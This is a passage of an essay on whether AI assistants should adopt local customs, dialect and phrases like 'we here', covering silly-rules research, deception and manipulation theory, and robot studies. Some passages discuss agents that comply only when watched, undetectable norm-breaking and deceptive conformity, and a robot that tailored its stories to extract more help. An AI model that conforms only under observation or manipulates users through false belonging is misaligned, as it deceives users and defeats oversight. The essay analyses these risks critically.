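In the false alarm, about 75% of groups with d = 0.9 still existed after 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilizing. Silly rules limited the damage but didn't prevent it, since half the members still left a group that was worth staying in. In the real decline, a quick collapse is the better outcome because members are worse off if they stay.

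The result depends on the assumption that the same people enforce both kinds of rule. If a receptionist rebukes a caller for skipping the greeting, a patient in the waiting room may infer that the staff would also rebuke a colleague who gossiped about test results. That inference is correct in the model, where anyone who punishes violations of one rule punishes violations of every rule, but it would be wrong in a town where people insist on greetings and tolerate gossip.

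Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an AI system needs to know which rules are silly. Otherwise, it will expect silly rules to be as constant from place to place as important ones, and when it can't follow every rule, it will relax them all equally. For example, a clinic assistant with one minute left before a patient's appointment should skip the small talk but still give the warning about fasting.

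The researchers leave open whether AI agents should help enforce silly rules. If self-driving cars ignored the small courtesies of the road, human drivers might have fewer chances to see whether anyone still cared about rules. This may be the best reason for machines to take part in local customs. But the researchers also suggest that robots could make arbitrary norms rigid by enforcing them, which would make those norms less informative.

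### Learning to enforce rules

The 2018 model assumes that agents can punish. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, tested whether silly rules help a group learn to do so. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Each population had 12 artificial agents, and eight at a time gathered berries on a grid for 1,000 steps. Each berry was worth 4 points. One of the 24 kinds was poisonous and, 100 steps after being eaten, cut the value of every further berry to 1 point. By then an agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one was poisonous.

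Agents could also fire a beam that took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. One condition had no taboos. In another, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent by changing its colour in the other agents' view, and anyone who hit a marked agent received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. In a third condition, eating one particular harmless berry also left a mark.

Populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Populations with two taboos avoided it better than those with one, even though the second taboo had nothing to do with poison. Agents had to learn to punish the right targets before they benefited from avoiding the forbidden berries, and the second taboo gave them more early practice. It also seemed to help them keep punishing the right targets. Some populations with one taboo relapsed into punishing innocent agents, which lost the group 55 points each time,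 but none with two taboos did.

The effect on total reward was more limited. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, and groups with two taboos earned more reward in three of the middle ones. Only the differences in the third and fourth periods remained significant after correction for ten comparisons. The advantage later disappeared, possibly because the group kept giving up reward to enforce a useless rule. It tended to be larger with more agents, more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison worked, but it didn't grow steadily with any of these. In a later journal version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also report that the second taboo improved overall returns.

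The researchers, rather than the agents, created the taboos and the marks, and they rewarded agents for punishing correctly. The experiment shows that enforcing a pointless rule can be good practice for enforcing a useful one when the two look alike to the learner, mainly while the group is still learning.

The 2020 paper also gives a practical reason to obey rules that look pointless. Some Latin American groups add ash to maize when they cook it, and usually explain it only as tradition. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a disease that can kill. An assistant that dropped every custom it saw no reason for would sometimes drop a useful one like this.

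### Normative competence

Drawing on this work, Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar who co-wrote these papers, argues that AI agents need normative competence, the ability to learn through interaction which behaviours a community enforces and to act accordingly. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) make this argument in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

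The argument starts from the fact that instructions are always incomplete. Suppose a retailer tells an AI agent to choose suppliers by price, quality and reliability. One supplier has won a small-claims judgment against the retailer over unpaid bills and wants its money before it delivers again. The instructions don't cover this, and no list could cover every such case. A human buyer would fall back on the law and on what people in the trade consider decent. But laws and norms also have gaps, and they change, so an agent can't just learn them in training. When a case comes up, it has to judge how the community would classify each option and how likely anyone is to punish it. In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argued that static documents such as constitutions are not enough.

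On their formal definition, a competent agent does almost as well across a range of communities as one that knew each community's rules from the start. How close it can get is limited because, if the only way to discover a rule is to break it, every newcomer will give some offence. The clinic's assistant, for example, may have to annoy a few patients by using their first names before it learns to say "Mrs Hartley".

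They also want AI agents to help with enforcement, for example by refusing to do business with a firm that flouts the law. If machines replaced human trading partners and didn't do this, people would have less reason to obey the law. Hadfield told Patel (2025), in *Interview with Gillian Hadfield*, that her case is instrumental and not moral. Two agents with their own goals can deter a troublemaker only if both boycott him, so they need a shared view of what deserves a boycott. Because the argument is instrumental, people who disagree about morality can accept it. But it supports making agents competent in whatever norms a community enforces, and Leibo and colleagues note that some norms do material harm.

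### A theory of appropriate behaviour

The silly-rules models assume that agents maximise a numerical reward. Leibo and colleagues object that the modeller has to choose the numbers, and that small changes to them can alter the results dramatically. They explain human norms instead by modelling a person as something like a language model, which continues patterns it has absorbed from a culture. In effect, the person asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation.

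On this theory, a convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. They would act differently if enough of the examples they remember were different. Saying "nowt" for "nothing" and driving on the right are both conventions in this sense. A sanction is an expression of approval or disapproval, and it influences both its target and everyone else who hears of it. A behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it, or discourages the alternative, among people who are mostly strangers to one another.

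Some norms are explicit, such as laws. Others are implicit, such as how far apart to stand, and people absorb these by repetition. Leibo and colleagues think that when the two conflict, people usually follow the implicit norm. They compare this to language models, whose behaviour changes more reliably with retraining than with instructions. By the same reasoning, a clinic that tells its AI assistant to follow the town's customs should expect it to sometimes revert to habits from its training.

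They also conjecture that newcomers adopt a population's norms by observing what its members sanction. This is a prediction about the agents in their theory, which models human behaviour, rather than advice for AI agents. In the theory, appropriate behaviour also depends on who is acting. For example, a judge may do things in court that a litigant may not. The clinic's assistant would therefore have to work out what a machine that works for the clinic should do in this town, which may differ from what a local would do. An earlier version, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), distinguishes behaviour that is appropriate among strangers from behaviour that is appropriate because of a personal history. A greeting is appropriate among strangers, but "We here look after our own" implies a history that the assistant doesn't have.

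### From obeying a convention to displaying it

The silly-rules papers give good reasons for an AI system to understand a community's arbitrary rules and usually to obey them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't go on to claim that the system should display local conventions as a sign that it shares the community's norms, and their model doesn't support that claim. The scofflaw in the model obeys whenever the bystander is a punisher, but would break the same rule in front of someone else. Onlookers therefore learn about the bystander from the scofflaw's obedience, and nothing about the scofflaw. Likewise, an assistant's politeness is evidence that somebody at the clinic or in the town insists on manners, not that the assistant shares the community's norms.

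An assistant's local manners are evidence of its own norms only if assistants that keep the important rules display local conventions more often than assistants that don't. In the 2018 model, enforcing silly rules goes with enforcing important ones because the modellers define punishers that way. A developer can add the local dialect to a language model with one line of instructions, without changing how it handles private information. Training might still create some link between local style and conduct, but showing this would require evidence from AI systems rather than a model of human groups.

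False displays would also have to be unprofitable, as they are in a coordination game. But a company that runs an assistant may well profit when patients trust it with more than they should. The small loss that punishers accept in the 2018 model doesn't solve this problem, because the model assumes that non-punishers never accept the same loss to pass as punishers.

Some local conventions don't apply to outsiders. People in the town expect a greeting from anyone who phones, so that convention applies to an assistant too. But they don't expect outsiders to say "we here", just as the Catalan speakers in Woolard's report didn't expect Castilians to address them in Catalan.

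### Whether visible compliance is only advertising

Critics can go further and argue that an assistant's good manners are only for show. People notice whether it greets them properly, so it has good reason to do so regardless of how it handles their data. This objection reflects a distinction that Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell draw between normative competence, which means achieving one's goals while avoiding sanctions, and normative compliance, which means following the rules even when nobody is likely to punish a violation. They accept that a highly competent agent could break norms in ways that are hard to detect, and they regard only the compliant agent as trustworthy. Wynn and colleagues also caution that models that learn social conventions easily could make deceptive conformity and manipulation easier.

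The best reply is that an assistant's repeated compliance with enforced rules is evidence of how it will behave in other matters. An assistant that has followed a town's rules through thousands of calls, with people ready to complain, has shown that it can tell what they object to and adjust. If they would object just as effectively to a breach of confidence, its record gives them some reason to expect discretion too, much as it would with a new neighbour.

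A clean record is stronger evidence of good behavior when misbehavior is more likely to be caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bad assistant leaks private information in one call out of 100. If the clinic detects half of all leaks, the assistant has only about an 8% chance of getting through 500 calls undetected, so a clean record is fairly strong evidence. If the clinic detects one leak in 100, the chance is about 95%, and a clean record is almost no evidence. These probabilities are the same whether or not the assistant greets callers correctly.

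The reply therefore works for rules whose violations people can see, such as those about greetings. For rules whose violations are hard to see, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose institutions to help people check an agent's conduct. Certificate authorities, which now verify the identity of websites, could also certify that an agent meets certain standards of behaviour, and revoke the certificate if it no longer did. Reputation networks, like the ratings on shopping sites, could record how an agent has behaved over time. Patients could learn more about confidentiality from either of these than from an agent's dialect. The proposal also includes a check that the agent now running is the one that earned the certificate. Without that check, the clinic could replace its model but keep the same voice and dialect, and patients could not tell from listening that the old record no longer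 applied.

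## The case that displaying group markers is deceptive

Researchers at the University of Manitoba built Sam, a robot that passersby could stop and help. Sam learned a little about each person's background and changed its story and text to match. Sanoubari, Seo and colleagues (2019) report in *Good Robot Design or Machiavellian?* that people helped Sam for significantly longer when it matched their background.

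The researchers first saw this as a success but later had doubts. They wrote that Sam had effectively deceived people to get more work out of them, and that the people gained little from it directly. The researchers asked other roboticists whether this was good design or manipulation.

The experiment tested ordinary passersby, so it is good evidence that matching can change what people do for a machine outside the laboratory. It is weaker evidence about markers, because Sam changed its story as well as its wording, and a dialect alone might have had less effect. People may have stayed because they felt that Sam was one of them, or just because a familiar story was easier to follow. Whether Sam deceived anyone depends partly on which explanation is right.

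### Deceiving without a false statement

An assistant could deceive people by using a dialect, even though a dialect isn't a statement and so can't by itself be a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definitions of lying and deceiving. To lie is to make a statement to someone that you believe is false, intending them to believe it. To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false, which doesn't require a false statement. A man who puts on a police uniform without being a police officer can deceive people without stating anything, and one of the entry's examples is a person who says something true in a fake accent.

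The clinic's assistant could deceive patients in the same way. If the manager chose the dialect to make patients think a local receptionist was on the line, and they believe it, the clinic has deceived them about who is speaking, even though "Have nowt to eat while nine" is sound advice.

"We here look after our own" is closer to a palter, a true statement used to suggest something false. Another example in the entry is greeting a famous person by first name so that others will take you for a close friend. The clinic's doctors and nurses may live in the town and look after its people, so "we" may be true of them. But the patient hears it from the assistant and may assume that "we" includes the assistant.

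On this definition, deception requires that somebody believe something false. Few adults would believe that a robot had grown up in their culture, so Sam probably didn't deceive people about that. Some passersby may have assumed that people like them had built Sam. Others may have simply enjoyed the story without any view about who built Sam. If so, the extra time they gave Sam would not be evidence of deception.

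The definition also requires an intention, and it is doubtful whether a robot or a language model has any. The requirement may still be met, because people can deceive one another through machines. The entry mentions typing false answers into a cash machine as a way of lying to the bank. If Sam deceived anybody, the deceivers were presumably its designers.

The case is harder when a manager chose the dialect only to make patients comfortable and never thought about what they would infer from it. Many philosophers would say that this manager misled patients without deceiving them. Chisholm and Feehan use a broader definition, which covers unintentional deception and letting someone keep a false belief. On their view, the clinic deceives its patients if it learns that many of them mistake the assistant for a person and does nothing.

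### When adapting to people becomes manipulation

Philosophers agree even less about manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Dialect puts little pressure on anyone, but it could count as trickery or as influence that bypasses reason.

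Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Sam's choice of story fits this definition if, as seems likely, passersby didn't know that Sam had picked the story to suit them. The clinic assistant's use of dialect fits if the assistant guesses a patient's dialect from her postcode, but not if she chooses the dialect from a menu.

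In Robert Noggle's 1996 version of the trickery view, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. This is broader than deception. A patient who knows she is talking to software may still feel a neighbourly warmth that the situation doesn't justify. If the company set out to produce that feeling so that she would agree to something, it manipulated her without giving her a false belief.

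An obvious reply is that people adapt to strangers all the time. They soften their accents, pick up each other's words and dress up for job interviews. An interview outfit is poor evidence of what a candidate is like from day to day, but it would be odd to call wearing it manipulation. Shlomo Cohen does call many of the small influences that ease social awkwardness manipulation, but he concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad.

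This reply shows that adapting one's speech is not wrong in itself, but it is a weaker defense of Sam. Interviewers know that candidates dress up, and they allow for it. Someone who meets a robot on the way to lunch has no reason to suspect that it would have told the next person a different story.

Defenders can also point out that an assistant has to speak in some style and that every style influences people. The entry on manipulation answers a similar defence of "nudges", which are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards a better option. In its example, Jones is travelling to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that he is bound to bump into people, and he uses this as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Similarly, a clinic has to choose some style for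 its assistant, but it may choose one because patients understand it or because it makes them less likely to question what they hear.

Sometimes nobody decides to exploit local loyalty. Suppose the clinic's software tries out ten styles and keeps the one in which patients most often accept its advice. It might settle on the town's dialect, with plenty of "we here". Some philosophers would say that manipulation requires intention, and others that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. The account that seems to fit this case best is Michael Klenk's, which holds that manipulators influence people without caring whether their method shows those people any reasons for doing what the manipulator wants. Software that counts only accepted advice fits that description, because a patient who accepts a wrong answer raises the score as much as one who accepts a right answer. The clinic could largely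 fix this by scoring each style on how well patients tell right answers from wrong ones.

Manipulation can also benefit people, as it would if the dialect got more patients to fast properly. The entry describes one view on which manipulation always counts against an action, though good results can outweigh it. On that view, the clinic should prefer any honest method that works equally well. On another view, some manipulation isn't wrong at all, such as when a play works on its audience's emotions. Neither view does much to justify the manipulation in Sam's case, since the robot got the benefit and the passersby did the work.

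### Which false belief a dialect could cause

In *Robot Betrayal*, John Danaher offers a definition of deception designed for machines. A robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to it, and this serves an ulterior end, either the robot's own or somebody else's. The definition doesn't require conscious intentions, which is useful when people disagree about whether robots have them. Danaher then divides robotic deception by what the signal is about. The division was meant for physical robots, but it works equally well for a voice on the phone.

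| Kind of deception | What the signal does | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| External state | Misrepresents the world outside the robot | "Everybody round here has had their flu jab", when few people have |
| Superficial state | Suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks | A voice that seems to belong to someone who grew up in the town and cares what the neighbours think |
| Hidden state | Conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot has | Neighbourly chat that keeps a patient from noticing that the software is analysing her voice |

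Dialect alone rarely misrepresents the outside world, though it might make a false claim about the town more believable. Any false belief it causes is most likely to be about the speaker, so it belongs in the second row. Danaher argues that cases in that row are usually not deception.

The argument rests on what Danaher calls ethical behaviourism. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly. Danaher's partner has to judge from his behaviour whether he loves her, and if behaviour is good enough evidence between people, it should be good enough for robots. So a robot that consistently acts as if it cares about someone gives that person good reason to treat the care as genuine. Danaher is making a claim about evidence and doesn't say that feelings are only behaviour. The behaviour also has to be complete and consistent. Painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, but a robot that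 follows people with its gaze and describes their clothes can probably see.

Sherry Turkle, one of the critics Danaher has in mind, holds that "simulated feeling is never feeling". But even if Danaher is right about feelings, his argument doesn't extend to everything a dialect suggests. Growing up in a town, unlike a private inner state, can be checked against school records and neighbours' memories, and no amount of convincing behaviour can make it true. A man from Kent who has perfected a Yorkshire accent still grew up in Kent. Patients who infer a local upbringing from the assistant's voice are wrong.

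Phrases such as "we here" are also likely to fail Danaher's test of consistency. Danaher accepts that a signal is deceptive when it conflicts with a robot's other signals. The same model might say "we here" to a caller in Yorkshire and, a minute later, to one in Glasgow. Someone who heard both calls would notice the conflict at once, but each caller hears only her own.

Danaher builds on work by Isaac and Bridewell, who count pandering as a form of deception. They use the word for talk that flatters a particular audience regardless of whether it is true. "We here look after our own" is pandering if the company puts it into every clinic's assistant without checking how well the clinics look after their patients.

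Danaher also thinks people should always ask whose motives a robot's signals serve, and calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question. In Edmond Rostand's play, Cyrano writes love letters for the handsome Christian, and Roxane falls in love with Christian, believing the words are his. Sam's stories served the people who wanted the work done. A patient can't tell from the voice whether the clinic's dialect is meant to help her understand her instructions or to help a supplier sell her a private scan.

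### Upbringing, accountability and local sanctions

Critics can complain more specifically that a local voice misleads people about the assistant's background and what it has to lose. When a stranger speaks like a local, people assume that he grew up nearby. They also tend to assume that they could find him again, and that he would suffer if he behaved badly, because neighbours would gossip about him or stop inviting him. These assumptions are much of what makes an accent useful. In the coordination model by McElreath and colleagues, markers are unlikely to become informative unless people acquire some of them along with local rules. McElreath and colleagues explain cooperation within marked groups by punishment, though their model doesn't include it. The assistant didn't grow up in the town and loses nothing if people there shun it.

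Suppose a patient wants to tell the clinic about her drinking but is afraid her employer will find out. If a receptionist from the next street answers, the patient has some protection, because the receptionist could lose her job and several friends by gossiping. If an AI assistant answers in the same dialect, the patient may feel equally safe, even though the assistant has no job or friends to lose. Her mistake isn't about whether the assistant has feelings, so Danaher's argument doesn't address it.

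The comparison with people who adapt their speech answers only part of this complaint. A nurse from Poland who has worked in the town for ten years may say "nowt". Anyone who infers that she grew up there is mistaken, but nobody would accuse her of deceiving them. The more important inference, that she has a stake in the town, is correct, because she lives among her patients and has a job and a reputation to lose. The assistant didn't grow up there and has nothing to lose. A closer comparison is a call-centre worker abroad whose employer tells him to fake a Yorkshire accent and say he is round the corner. That would be deceptive too, so the complaint isn't a prejudice against machines.

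The clinic might answer that it is accountable even if its software isn't. It has premises in the town, patients can complain or leave, and it can replace an assistant that misbehaves. Similarly, interpreters put a doctor's words into the patient's language, and even say "I" when they mean the doctor, without deceiving anyone, because the doctor remains responsible for the advice and the patient knows whose advice it is.

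This defence works well for "have nowt to eat while nine", where the assistant puts the clinic's own instruction into the patient's words, but poorly for kinship phrases that nobody at the clinic wrote or would say. The dialect also gives patients no information about accountability, since the clinic is just as accountable when its assistant speaks standard English, and a company with no office within 200 miles could use the same voice.

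Finally, defenders can say that a voice can't deceive anyone who knows where it came from. This fully answers the concern about upbringing, since nobody who knows that a language model is speaking will think it grew up in the town. It is a weaker answer to the concern about accountability, because a patient may know that she is talking to an AI and still suppose that local people set it up, or that it answers to them. To avoid that mistake, she would also need to know why it talks the way it does. Whether disclosure gives people that understanding in practice is a separate question.

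Displaying group markers does harm even if everybody understands that an AI agent using them isn't a member of the group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 of every 100 phone calls in a town's dialect come from people who live nearby. Then companies start making automated calls in the dialect, one for every such call from a person. Fewer than half of the calls in dialect now come from someone local. Sensible listeners stop treating a local voice on the phone as evidence that the caller is local, so the automated calls no longer fool them. But a real neighbour who rings a stranger about a lost dog now meets the same suspicion as any other caller.

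### Humanlike voices and misplaced attachment

Danaher describes several versions of a broader objection to anything that makes machines seem human. Turkle worries that robots which cry or express concern trick people into thinking the relationship is mutual. Kaminski and colleagues imagine a robot whose eyes turn politely away while a hidden camera keeps recording. Leong and Selinger point to psychological evidence that humanlike features trigger automatic responses, which makes people easier to exploit. A chatty local voice could have a similar effect to the robot's averted eyes, because a patient may talk to it as she would to a neighbor and forget that the software stores every word.

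Danaher takes this kind of concealment much more seriously than simulated feeling, and sometimes calls it betrayal. His idea of betrayal comes from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes thin relations, such as buying something in a shop, from thick ones, such as family and friendship. A shared history and a sense of belonging hold thick relations together, and people in them owe one another loyalty. Danaher argues that people can have thick relations with some robots, and that such a robot owes loyalty to its user, even when this conflicts with its manufacturer's interests.

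If that is right, a company takes on a serious obligation when its assistant says "we here", because the company is claiming the belonging that makes a relation thick. A company that wants to keep the right to sell its callers' data should therefore not use the phrase. Most people would probably hesitate to describe a few phone calls about blood tests as a thick relation, and Danaher would consider a customer's relation with a café's coffee-making robot thin. But Danaher also notes that some professional relationships, such as between lawyer and client, carry special duties of loyalty without friendship. Such a relationship seems a better model for a clinic.

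Philosophers disagree about how much of this is deception, as Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) describe. Johnson and Verdicchio hold that a robot's appearance of suffering is deceptive. Sorell and Draper consider a robot's design deceptive only if it misleads people into believing that the robot is a real human or animal. By their standard, the clinic's text messages are not deceptive as long as patients know that software writes them, but a lifelike voice on the phone might be. This standard looks too lenient for group markers, because a patient can know that she is talking to a machine and still wrongly believe that her neighbours oversee it.

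Damiano and Dumouchel, whose work Danaher also discusses, defend humanlike cues on different grounds, arguing that the cues trigger emotional responses directly and that these responses help people and robots coordinate without requiring any false belief. That may be true, but it makes it harder to argue that knowledge protects people. If a patient's warmth towards the local voice doesn't depend on a belief, correcting her beliefs may not remove it. The clinic would not be deceiving her, but it could still be manipulating her in Noggle's sense.

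Another defence compares the assistant to a performer. In *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, Coeckelbergh (2017) analyses speaking machines in terms of stage magic and illusion. An actor who plays a Yorkshire farmer doesn't deceive the audience, because he doesn't intend them to believe that he farms. They also don't have to know how he learned the accent, just as people at a magic show know there is a trick without knowing how it works. But an actor can stop performing and lie to the audience. The entry on lying gives the example of an actor who speaks a line about his life being too short so that the audience will believe he is really dying.

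The comparison works well for a museum whose AI guide plays a Victorian mill worker, because visitors know it is an act and little depends on it. It works badly for the clinic, where a patient told "We here want you to have nowt while nine" must take the instruction literally but treat the "we" as part of an act.

The worry about humanlike machines is a reason for restraint in all conversational systems, not just those that use dialect. An assistant that says "I'm so sorry to hear that" in a newsreader's accent also sounds human, and a lonely patient might become just as attached to it. The worry is a special reason to avoid local speech only if local speech makes people anthropomorphise more, which it would take experiments to establish.

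### Using a minority's speech

The objection from appropriation applies even if no one is deceived. Teachers have often corrected people for speaking a minority's sociolect, and employers have turned them down for it. A company that gives its chatbot the same sociolect may earn goodwill and sales from it without asking its speakers or sharing anything with them. The company may also get the speech wrong in ways that repeat an old stereotype.

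The usual defences do little to answer this complaint. People may be more offended once they know exactly how a company produced the voice. Humans who put on another group's speech can also cause offence, and actors who imitate other groups' accents face the same criticism, so the comparison with human adaptation supports the complaint more than it answers it. The comparison with interpreters is more useful, provided that people want the service. A patient who finds official English hard to follow benefits from instructions in her own variety of English, whoever wrote the software.

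Caricature is partly a matter of accuracy, which a developer can check. Suppose people in the clinic's town say "nowt" about three times in ten and "nothing" the rest of the time. An assistant that always says "nowt" is using a real local word, but it sounds like someone doing an impression. Recordings of residents' speech would help the developer correct this, but they wouldn't show whether residents want a machine to speak like them at all. Even an accurate imitation can feel like mockery, as participants in chatbot studies have complained.

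Appropriation depends more on consent and on who benefits. The complaint is much weaker if speakers of the variety build the assistant, or commission it and can change it. But a group rarely has one opinion, and no committee can consent for everyone who speaks the variety. A menu lets each patient choose what she wants to hear, but it doesn't settle who should profit from the voice. Refusing to offer the variety also has a drawback, because the clinic then addresses everyone in the standard language, the default criticized in the argument from fairness.

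People with the least power may have the most at stake. The entry on manipulation suggests that people who lack social and political power are almost certainly more vulnerable to it. A patient whom officials have treated badly all her life has good reason to be relieved to hear a voice that sounds like her family. She may get care she would otherwise have avoided if the company behind the voice means well, but she is also the patient it can most easily mislead with a familiar voice if it doesn't.

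## The case for following manners without claiming membership

A clinic can adopt some local conventions and reject others. On the intermediate view, an AI agent should use a convention if it helps people understand the agent or satisfies a rule that applies to the agent. It should avoid conventions that mainly signal "I am one of you", unless the user asks for them. The clinic's assistant would therefore greet callers properly, say "Mrs Hartley" and understand "nowt". It wouldn't say "we here", and it would normally speak dialect only to patients who had chosen it.

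Since one sentence can convey several things, developers need a way to identify a convention's main message. They could ask what a courteous outsider would do in the same role. A Polish doctor in her first week at the clinic would ask callers how they were, but she wouldn't tell them "we here look after our own". Developers could also remove the convention and see what the patient loses. The call becomes rude without the greeting, but a patient who doesn't hear "we here" still knows when to stop eating and has no reason to feel slighted.

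The two tests sometimes give different results. The new doctor wouldn't say "nowt" either, but a patient who is confused after an operation might follow dialect more easily than standard English. In that case, the intermediate view allows dialect because it helps him understand.

This position keeps the best-supported argument for local conventions, that an agent should know and obey a community's arbitrary rules, and drops the phrases that critics find most deceptive. It doesn't fully protect people, though, because a patient can also put too much trust in an assistant that merely has good manners.

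### A version from robotics

A greeting robot has to choose a convention with little information about the person in front of it. Hussain, Bhura and colleagues (2026), in *S.E.A.G.R*, describe a prototype for events such as conferences. It reads a visitor's badge with a camera and looks up the nationality and preferred language the visitor gave, instead of inferring their culture from their appearance. Visitors from Japan get a bow and "Konnichiwa", those from India get "Namaste" with the matching gesture, and those from Nigeria get a nod and "Hello". If the robot can't match the badge, it nods, says a neutral greeting and keeps a cautious distance.

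The robot does guess people's moods from their faces, but only to set the size of its greeting gesture. It makes the gesture at full size for someone who looks relaxed, at 65% for someone who looks stressed, and at 85% if it can't tell. Limiting the guesswork to mood is sensible because a mistake there only makes a bow slightly too small, whereas misjudging someone's culture could insult them.

The design only partly fits the intermediate view. It uses greetings as manners, and people would not take a laptop with servo motors to be Japanese. But nationality is a poor guide to how a particular person likes to be greeted. Many Indian Muslims, for example, would not greet one another with "Namaste". Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that a robot performing such gestures may seem patronising, and suggest letting people state a preference when they register.

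They also consider why a robot shouldn't just say "Hello, how can I help you?", as human staff usually do. They answer that staff can adapt once the conversation starts but robots lack that flexibility, so a culturally informed opening helps to build rapport. This argument could just as well support the opposite conclusion, because a robot that can't notice when a greeting has gone wrong has good reason to start with a safe one. For places without badges, the researchers themselves propose starting with a neutral greeting and then adapting to the person's response. They haven't tested either approach with users.

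In AI ethics, this view can draw on Leibo and colleagues' theory of appropriateness, because a clinic's machine has a role in the town that comes with manners but differs from a neighbour's.

### Five examples

Local units and dates are the easiest case. An assistant that writes "03/04" for 4 March, as Americans do, will bring British patients in a month late. Writing "4 March" avoids the problem. A fasting blood sugar of 7 in British units is 126 in American ones, so a patient who gets her result on the wrong scale could be badly frightened. Readers learn almost nothing about who the speaker is from the use of a local format. But a patient could still wrongly infer that the advice is local too, when the software has only converted the numbers in an American guideline. The developer should check the content as well as the format, or have the assistant name the guideline it is using.

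Choosing between formal and informal address is a little harder. A German speaker normally says *Sie* to an adult stranger and *du* to friends, relatives and children. If the assistant calls a patient *du*, she might infer a familiarity that doesn't exist, or think that the clinic is treating her like a child. Formal address implies less, but the most formal option isn't always best. Swedes have used *du* with nearly everyone for decades, so it doesn't suggest friendship, and the formal *ni* can sound cold. The assistant should use whatever form local people expect from a stranger in its position.

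Some languages make it difficult to be polite without making a claim about oneself. Polite Thai speakers end many sentences with a particle, and men and women use different ones. The greeting robot's "Sawasdee" has no particle, which would sound curt from a person. If the developers added one, the robot would sound male or female. Few listeners would believe that a machine has a sex, so the particle would mislead them only slightly, but the robot still can't follow the rule without indicating one.

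A delivery robot that waits its turn for a lift is following a rule that protects the people around it. They can see its good conduct and don't have to infer it from a marker. In some places, a newcomer asks who is last instead of joining a line, then goes after that person. A robot there would need to ask the question and answer it when the next person arrives. Onlookers might wrongly conclude that a robot that queues well will also notice a child running across its path. They might also assume that it understands the point of queueing. If a company sends ten robots to a bakery for one loaf each and each waits its turn, they all follow the rule, but the next customer has to wait behind ten machines when she would have expected the company to take one place.

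Suppose a patient picks the town's dialect from the clinic's menu. She knows why the assistant talks as it does, so she is unlikely to think it comes from the area. But she might infer that it understands the dialect as well as it speaks it. A system could produce a convincing "nowt" and still misunderstand a patient who mumbles the word over a bad line. She might also assume that local people built it. The clinic can test the assistant's comprehension before offering the dialect, and can state on the menu who makes the assistant. A patient who chooses a dialect hasn't asked the assistant to claim to belong to the town, so it should still leave out "we here".

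Of all the markers of membership, "we" used for a nation or faith is the one an AI agent has the clearest reason to avoid. A Muslim patient might ask during Ramadan whether a blood test would break her fast. If the assistant answers "we can have blood tests while fasting", she may infer that it is a fellow believer who keeps the fast, and trust its answer as she would that of someone who has had to decide the question for himself. The assistant could instead say that many Muslim scholars hold that a blood test doesn't break the fast, and suggest that she ask someone she trusts. That is just as polite and more informative, because she learns whose opinion she is getting.

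Some uses of "we" are fine. An assistant can say "We have received your form" on behalf of a clinic that has received it. It can also quote a prayer that contains "we", or read a patient's own letter back to her. Software that deleted every "we" would damage all these sentences, so developers need to check which group the word refers to.

### What developers' rules allow

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI issued a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company said that models need to understand human values to judge situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes following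 relevant social and professional norms, which covers most of what the intermediate view means by manners.

OpenAI dropped most of its detailed rules about style at the same time, and models should now adapt their style to what people prefer. It kept a stricter rule for opinions: models should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and they shouldn't infer that request from what someone seems to want to hear. This is close to the distinction between manners and membership. A patient who writes in dialect may reasonably get a reply in dialect, because dialect is a matter of style. Speaking as a Yorkshireman or a Catholic is arguably more like taking a perspective, so the assistant should wait for her to ask. However, the rule is about opinions, and applying it to an assistant's use of "we" extends it.

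Newsroom America summarises honesty as a model being truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. An assistant that told a patient it had fasted yesterday would clearly break this rule. The rule is harder to apply to dialect, because speaking in a dialect doesn't state anything.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the new version also has rules for a model's memories of a user. A model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and it should keep what the user said apart from what it has inferred. Inferred preferences never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. If a patient once asked for a joke in dialect, the assistant shouldn't give her next test result in dialect. If she chose standard English, it shouldn't switch because her postcode suggests she might like the local variety.

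There is some tension over how openly a model should adapt to a user. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the guidance in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should use what it knows about a user silently or naturally when it can. But according to KIberblick, it should also answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly. An assistant could therefore match a patient's dialect without announcing it, as long as it explained itself when she asked. Someone who never thinks to ask would remain unaware of the influence, which worries people who define manipulation as hidden influence.

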